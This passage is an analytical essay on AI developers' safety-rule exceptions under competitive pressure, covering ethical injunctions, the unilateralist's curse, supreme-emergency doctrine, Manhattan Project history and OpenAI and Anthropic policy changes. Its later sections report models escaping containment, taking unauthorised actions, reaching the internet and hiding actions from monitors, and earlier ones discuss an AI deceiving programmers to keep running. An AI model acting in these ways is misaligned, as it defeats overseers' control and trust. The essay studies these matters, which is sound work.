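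*Ethical Injunctions* proposes a stronger safeguard, in which the AI shuts itself down if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is the right thing to do. The shutdown has to be automatic, because an AI with faulty goals would probably calculate that it should keep running. Yudkowsky hoped that a self-modifying AI would preserve this rule if it understood that its goals were incomplete, but he admitted he had not worked out the mathematics.

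An AI that no longer cares about being Friendly may not care about its injunctions either. Yudkowsky therefore thought injunctions were mainly useful for letting the programmers and a sound AI work together against later versions that might go wrong. Builders can likewise guard against their own later judgment, since they may judge exceptions better today than when a rival is about to finish.

### One exception among many projects

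Even unbiased builders would make too many exceptions if each project decided for itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each will do so if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. Some estimates are too high and others too low. Because one person can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic estimate. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it.

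If each of *N* independent projects has a probability *p* of wrongly breaking a rule, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is 5%, the chance is about 40% for ten projects and over 99% for a hundred. To keep the chance at 5% with ten projects, each would have to reduce its own probability to about 0.5%.

Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead depends on how bad the action is. If people's errors follow a bell curve and the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten.

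These calculations assume that people's errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably share many of their errors. If so, the chance that at least one project breaks the rule is lower than the formula gives, but the chance that several break it together is higher. The model also assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but some projects could build a safer emergent design than others.

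A project can allow for the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone. Its decision matters only if all the others decline, so it should judge its own estimate as if they had. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse therefore doesn't affect every kind of agent. This is right in theory, but a real project would need to know roughly how many others face the same choice and resist the thought that it understands the situation better than they do.

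Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour a general rule against acting alone. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, presumably thought it would be wrong, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue that people have usually benefited when someone acted alone. But history is a poor guide to actions that could kill everyone, because nobody would have survived to record such a mistake.

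One of Bostrom and colleagues' cases closely resembles the race exception. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, having come to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively. In an AI race, overestimating the danger from a rival and underestimating the danger from one's own side would both push a team towards switching.

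### The case for allowing exceptions

The danger of a German bomb has also persuaded people that some rules need exceptions. *Ethical Injunctions* proposes that nobody should ever murder an innocent person who has helped them, then tests this rule against a wartime case. Norwegian saboteurs had boarded the ferry *Hydro* to destroy its cargo of heavy water, which Germany needed for its nuclear research. A watchman found them but agreed to overlook them after they told him they were escaping from the Gestapo. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, considered warning him but thought this might endanger the mission, so he thanked the man and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank.

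Yudkowsky thinks Germany would very likely have failed to build a bomb anyway, but he can't condemn the saboteurs. He also doubts that he could endorse any rule that binds people regardless of what they know, because nothing guarantees that following it would turn out well. An absolute rule against emergent designs has the same weakness, since it would forbid a team to build one even if that were the only remaining way to prevent a disaster.

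The British philosopher R. M. Hare suggested a way to keep firm rules without treating them as sacred. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules they have learned, such as not to lie. At the critical level, they work out which rules have the best consequences and what to do when two rules conflict. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias could think critically about every action, but ordinary people do better if they mostly follow good rules.

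A reader of *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* pointed out that Hare had already discussed the problem at length. Yudkowsky takes a similar position, calling the ban on letting ends justify means "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up", because people who follow it get better results.

Under Hare's scheme, builders would choose a rule in calm conditions and follow it during the race. But they would find it hard to tell when a case is unusual enough to reconsider the rule. Many moments in a race will feel unusual, and builders will have little time to think about any of them.

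Allowing exceptions can also remove the opportunities that make them attractive. LessWrong's *Ethical Injunction* gives the example of a priest who hears someone confess to planning a murder. It seems obvious that the priest should report it, but he has the chance only because murderers expect priests to keep confessions secret. If they knew that priests reported them, they would stop confessing. Similarly, a rival might let a careful project inspect its systems in return for a promise not to copy them. If the rival knows that this promise lapses whenever the race looks desperate, it will refuse the inspection, and the careful project will have to guess how dangerous the rival is.

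### Is an AI race a supreme emergency?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer tried to define an exception so narrow that it would hardly ever apply. He held that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a supreme emergency, when a nation faces an imminent danger far worse than an ordinary defeat. The doctrine also requires that the attacks be needed to avoid the disaster. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends it.

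Walzer's main example was Britain's bombing of German cities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he thought a supreme emergency justified it until roughly the end of 1941, while a Nazi victory looked likely. After that, he considered it simply immoral. He also thought that leaders who must kill innocent people in a real emergency are still guilty of doing wrong.

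An AI that might kill everyone or rule them permanently is clearly a grave enough danger, but it is harder to show that the danger is imminent. In 1940, Britain could see that the German army had reached the Channel. An AI team would have to forecast when its rival will finish, whether the rival's system will improve itself quickly, and whether that system will be safe.

Waiting for certainty could be fatal in a hard takeoff. Walzer faced a similar problem in deciding when a country may strike first. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he replaced the standard of imminent attack with "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. A reckless AI project is making active preparations, and waiting may well increase the risk, but the project probably doesn't intend to injure anyone. It might be just as dangerous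 without that intent, so a rule for AI could reasonably drop the intent condition. The rule would then allow many more exceptions, because it is easier to suspect a rival of carelessness than of malice.

The test of necessity is stricter still. A team would have to show that nothing less dangerous could work, including an agreement with its rival or help with the rival's safety. It would also have to show that switching was likely to succeed, since even the only option left can fail. It is doubtful that even Walzer's own example, the British bombing of German cities, meets this second condition. In August 1941 the Butt Report, a study for the British government, found that only about one in three of the aircraft thought to have attacked their targets had got within five miles of them.

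Unlike British bombing, which killed German civilians to save other people, an unsafe AI would endanger everyone, including the people the team meant to protect. A mistaken exception could therefore cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, a chapter by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, considers whether an enemy could use the same exemption. In an AI race, a rival almost certainly would. Two careful teams could each treat the other as a reason to switch to the less predictable path.

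In the preface to the 2006 edition of his book, Walzer argues that sanctions and inspections had already made Iraq harmless before the American invasion of 2003. Anyone weighing the likely harms could have favoured war only by being optimistic about how it would go. Walzer thinks leaders are not morally allowed such optimism when they impose the risks on other people. By this standard, a team should use a pessimistic estimate of its emergent design's safety, but not the most pessimistic estimate of its rival's, because that would again favour switching to the emergent design.

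The boundaries of such exceptions also tend to move. In a 1973 article, Walzer allowed leaders to do wrong for much less, including torturing a suspect to save hundreds of people and making a corrupt deal to win an election. He later restricted the exception to threats to a community's survival. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, says that rule utilitarians, who choose rules for their good consequences, usually allow exceptions well short of a supreme emergency. Builders who base their rule on consequences would probably be tempted to do the same, since there is always some slightly less desperate case in which breaking the rule seems to do more good.

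### Conditions, judges and deadlines

If builders allow exceptions, they can at least avoid deciding on them alone and under pressure. One way is to set the conditions in advance. Years before it expects to finish, a project might commit in writing to consider an emergent design only if two independent sources confirm that a rival is within six months of a self-improving AI, and the rival has refused an offer of safety talks. When the time came, the project would mainly have to check whether those conditions had been met.

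Fixed conditions also discourage a team from reopening the question until it gets the answer it wants. If each review had an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, a team that reviewed the question every month would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. In practice the team's judgements would be related, so the chance would be lower, but each new review would still add to it.

This approach has two weaknesses. Nobody can foresee every emergency, and the team can always rewrite its conditions. Yudkowsky thought an AI could reasonably add an exception to one of its injunctions if its reasons had nothing to do with wanting to use the exception now. A project could approximate this by delaying every change by six months, but it would then be less able to respond to a real surprise.

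An outside judge could do more to reduce false alarms. In the Bayes example, suppose the 207 teams that felt justified had to persuade a judge who approves 70% of warranted exceptions and 2% of unwarranted ones. The judge would approve about 6 of the 9 warranted exceptions and 4 of the 198 others. About 61% of approved exceptions would be warranted, compared with 4% when builders decide for themselves. But about 3 teams with good reasons would have to hold back, which could be disastrous if one of them was facing a real emergency.

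Having someone else judge the exception works only if that judge makes different mistakes from the builders. Judges may repeat the team's errors if they rely on its tests, or if the team pays them and can replace them. Any judge also needs reliable information about the rival, which the team itself may not have.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the projects capable of an action could vote on it, so that the decision follows the typical estimate instead of the most optimistic one. They cite American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing.

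But a vote among AI projects could be biased. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who thought an action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. Researchers who think nobody should build a seed AI don't usually start a company to build one, so a vote among the builders would leave them out. Including outsiders would correct this and give a vote to people who bear the risk, but it wouldn't help with a project that intends to ignore the result.

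An expiry date can keep an exception from outlasting the reasons for it. Britain kept bombing German cities for more than three years after the end of the emergency that, in Walzer's view, could have justified it. A project could make any exception lapse after three months unless the team justifies it again as fully as it did at the start. This suits steps that the team can reverse, such as research on an emergent design that it hasn't yet allowed to improve itself. Once such a system is acting in the world and rewriting its own code, letting its permission expire may not stop it.

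A hard takeoff would weaken all of these remedies, though not equally. If the decisive events took days, the project might have no time to call in a judge or withdraw permission. It would have to rely on conditions it had written earlier, and those would help only if its members had already agreed to obey them even when they no longer wanted to.

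## What have developers done when competition pressed on their safety rules?

There is no public record of a developer abandoning an analysable design for a seed AI because a rival was ahead. The closest case is OpenAI's use of looped layers in Astra. Astra's reasoning is harder to read than its predecessor's, though the looped layers may not be the cause.

People have often written down a safety rule, or a reason for taking a risk, and then come under pressure from a competitor. Comparing what they wrote with what they did is a fair test of whether such rules weaken under pressure. The Manhattan Project allows two such comparisons, and the published policies of AI companies allow several more. The companies were all training networks that nobody could analyse in advance, so their record is about safeguards and pauses, and we can't tell from it how a team would choose between two architectures.

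### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb feared that its heat might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the Earth. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton thought that even the slightest chance should stop all work on the bomb. Edward Teller, who had raised the possibility, gave the problem to a colleague, Emil Konopinski.

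A fire of this kind can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusing nitrogen nuclei faster than it loses energy through radiation. The physicists compared the two rates at a range of temperatures, using pessimistic assumptions about how readily the nuclei would fuse. The losses were always greater, so any such fire would go out. The margin was narrowest at extremely high temperatures, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains.

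Hans Bethe, another of the project's physicists, recalled in 1991 that Konopinski had shown ignition of the atmosphere to be "incredibly impossible". Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes him and a more cautious 1946 paper by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, which concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was not likely. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists had ruled out ignition before the first test in July 1945, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would wipe out all life.

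A team that believed it was racing Nazi Germany still analysed the worst thing that could happen. But the analysis took a few people a short time, and the result was the one everybody wanted, so we don't know what the project's leaders would have done if Konopinski had found a one-in-a-thousand chance of it happening.

The physicists also had an easier subject than the builders of a seed AI. They knew the main laws that govern hot air, and air, unlike a seed AI, does not redesign itself. Even so, the 1946 paper called for further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

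### Working on without the German threat

In *Leaving the bomb project*, Joseph Rotblat (1985) explained publicly for the first time why he had left the Manhattan Project. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes, he says he had convinced himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany.

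Rotblat made this exception for a narrow purpose because of a race, and the facts behind it had changed before he reached Los Alamos in 1944. Inside Science dates Germany's decision to give up most of its effort to 1942. In an interview that *Joseph Rotblat* reproduces, he says he saw from the beginning that his presence was not really justified. He stayed, unhappily, because he could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. A rival's secrecy makes such doubt very hard to remove, and while the doubt lasts, it can justify almost any amount of further work.

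In late 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had long since abandoned their bomb project, and he resigned. The Nuclear Museum's *Rotblat Account* records that he left before Christmas. Miller describes him as the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds. His colleagues tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

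Those who stayed could cite the war with Japan, so they were not necessarily thoughtless in carrying on. But Rotblat had wanted a bomb to deter another country from using one, and Japan was not close to having one. By then the project also had thousands of staff, a great deal of money and a nearly finished weapon, which made it easier to find a new reason to continue than to stop.

According to an interview summary from Digital Commonwealth, the American authorities nearly prevented Rotblat from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons. He was the one physicist who had checked whether the original justification still held, and he could not tell his colleagues what he had found. An expiry date on an exception would have helped only if someone had been free to say that the date had come.

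### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its models and deciding which safeguards they need. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It explained that the frontier of AI may shift. OpenAI would make the adjustment only if it first rigorously confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment, satisfied itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective.

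Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected more broadly that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". At the time, OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to abilities at its highest level of danger, and only one category, cyberattacks, triggered any safeguards against a model with the wrong goals.

Whether the clause is reasonable depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a poison will go to the least guarded system. If a rival's system already gives that help, OpenAI can relax its own rules without adding much harm.

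Loss of control is different because each unsafe system is a separate source of danger. Suppose a rival's AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If OpenAI relaxes its own rules until its AI has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster rises to almost 10%. Relaxing the rules for a self-improving AI would therefore rarely meet OpenAI's third condition, if assessed honestly, unless the company expected its own system to stop the rival's.

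The fourth condition also has a weakness, because it measures OpenAI's safeguards against a rival's. If the rival blocks half of all dangerous requests, a company that now blocks 99% could drop to 60% and still be more protective. One careless developer could therefore lower the standard for every company with a similar clause. The promise to announce any adjustment is probably the most useful of the four, because it lets outsiders object.

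### How Anthropic's exception grew

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before continuing. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

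The policy had always contained an exception for rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how it changed:

| Version | When a rival's conduct could loosen Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help to stop it |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | When another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
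| 3.0 (February 2026) | No emergency needed. Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and adds to it if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead |

The exception in the first version was close to Walzer's supreme emergency. In the second, an ordinary competitor with weaker rules was enough. The third dropped the pledge to pause and turned many of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Each revision widened the exception, a pattern that Yudkowsky thought should make people suspicious of their own reasons.

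In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. The third version also puts Anthropic in much the same position.

In the revision, Anthropic also promised to keep its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors did, and to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the costs were comparable. It began publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The board and a separate trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed relies partly on how little the company's models add to the total risk.

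Anthropic (2026) calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records an encouraging early result: in October 2026, Anthropic completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. But Anthropic assessed its own result, and the goal did not require it to hold anything back.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

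Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. It argued in the new policy that if a careful developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

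It also said its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund explain that because reaching a threshold could trigger a pause, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached one.

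The first argument has the same form as the race exception. It depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would replace it at the front, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. The company's statements also differ on how much being first matters. Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a company that isn't leading can still pull others towards better practices, though less powerfully.

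Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some no longer put any weight on AI companies' safety commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned all along that it might do so if competitors did not adopt similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that the company could not go back on its commitments, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

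One reader of that post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He says they contrasted it with vaguer promises and invited him to hold Anthropic accountable to it. If his account is right, the exception in the footnote had little effect on how staff explained the rule, and outsiders relied on a stronger commitment than the text contained.

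Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They think a company with a pledge to pause in its policy has a strong incentive to argue, when the pledge would apply, that its own model adds little risk, even if it adds a lot. They consider it better to admit the limits of the commitment. But they also think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may loosen their own commitments without adopting the Risk Reports.

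They also argue that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should press much harder for laws that bind all of them. This point is difficult for Anthropic to answer, though the company has since moved in this direction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it proposes that governments should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

### The pauses of 2026

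If competition reliably overrode caution, the companies would not have stopped work in 2026. They did so several times:

| Developer and month | What it held back | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Frontier training | An unreleased model escaped the closed environment that was meant to contain it |
| Anthropic, August | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 |
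| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

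*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during the August pause. Anthropic became the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the shelved release.

In the first three cases, the developer stopped after its safeguards had failed and some of the harm had reached other people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The shelved release is better evidence for caution because tests found the problem before the public had the model. But the company already had the model when it ran the tests, and could have been using it internally.

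The pauses did produce useful work. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired them before it resumed training on 1 October. The company also said it had found no easy way for agents to escape undetected by its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

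The search also showed how many weaknesses the ordinary safeguards had missed. They had been present while the models were training. Without the September escape, OpenAI might have gone some time without looking for them as hard.

The pauses were all short compared with the delay an analysable design might cause. OpenAI lost 11 days in September, whereas the smallest delay from any of the analysable networks described earlier might be a year and a half. A company may be willing to lose two weeks after an embarrassing failure and still refuse to lose a year because of a danger that nobody has yet seen.

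In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but in August it paused for several weeks. A reader of the new policy would not have predicted this, and a critic who said the company would never stop would have been wrong. But because no rule required the pause, none determined how long it should last or what Anthropic had to fix before it ended.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In his reply to Calvin, he mentioned delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included the company's heavy spending on computing to speed up its own AI research. Both lists can be accurate, because delaying a product reduces sales but need not slow the research that produces the next model, and that research matters more in a race to build a seed AI.

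### A threshold that Anthropic declared

The most direct test of a written rule on self-improvement came in November 2026. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Before February, it had two. The lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic promised to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

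Engineers usually call such a document a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer who needs a safety case before training has to show that the system is safe enough, and can't go ahead merely because nothing has gone wrong so far. For an emergent design, though, most of the evidence would still come from tests of earlier models.

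Version 3.0 replaced the two levels with one, at which AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case when its AI reaches that level. The company recommends that all developers produce a strong argument for safety, and commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it had not reached even the earlier threshold, at which it would issue a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

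METR published that review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a document for investors that it had met the main threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

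A cautious rule should encourage companies to declare a threshold on the basis of a forecast, since waiting for proof might mean waiting too long. The declaration also gives some support to Anthropic's claim that companies are more honest about thresholds that don't force them to stop. But it was easier to make than it would have been under the old policy, which would have required a safety case and perhaps a pause. Other pressures also encouraged candour at the time, including METR's review and the legal duty not to mislead investors.

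### Putting outsiders inside

Because a company is a poor judge of its own exceptions to its safety rules, several people have proposed giving outsiders access to the evidence. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its chip export controls.

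Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed. Amodei reports that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry.

Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses that the companies missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

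Competition also restricts these checks. METR saw sensitive data for its separate study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, but the company removed that data from the published version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

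His reason is serious, since publishing a recipe for acceleration could make a race worse. But the same reason would justify hiding whatever matters most. A partial remedy is METR's right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. He also expects that a company determined to mislead could write a Risk Report that meets any formal requirement. Auditors would help only if a bad report had consequences. At present, evaluators can warn people, but the developer decides whether to stop.

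### A speed limit on self-improvement

In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and a wider effort to pace frontier development. He still rejects a halt, arguing that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed people could build powerful AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out it was wrong.

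The speed limit is the proposal closest to the problem of seed AI. It would require a developer to wait for a set period before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

A fixed wait between versions slows fast progress much more than slow progress. In the earlier example of ten redesigns in two years, each twice as fast as the last, the tenth takes less than a day. If every new version has to wait 14 days before it starts work on the next, the ten redesigns take about four months longer, and the system can't complete more than about 26 a year, however fast it becomes. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add 18 to 27 months and allow only four to six redesigns a year.

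In practice the delay would slow research less, because older models could continue the work while the newest one was held back. People would also have to use the time well. Two weeks is enough to run a standard set of tests, but any fault those tests can't detect would remain.

Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks. Even if all progress stopped for those six weeks, a year at METR's estimated pace, 1.9 times the old one, would still bring about as much progress as 1.7 years at the old pace. Amodei says the delay let staff move to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. He has promised to extend it if he isn't satisfied by January.

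This is the best case so far of a leading developer holding back before anything had gone wrong. But Anthropic, acting alone while its competitors were under no such limit, chose a waiting period of 14 days. It recommends a longer one for all developers, and Amodei says at least 60 days would be appropriate.
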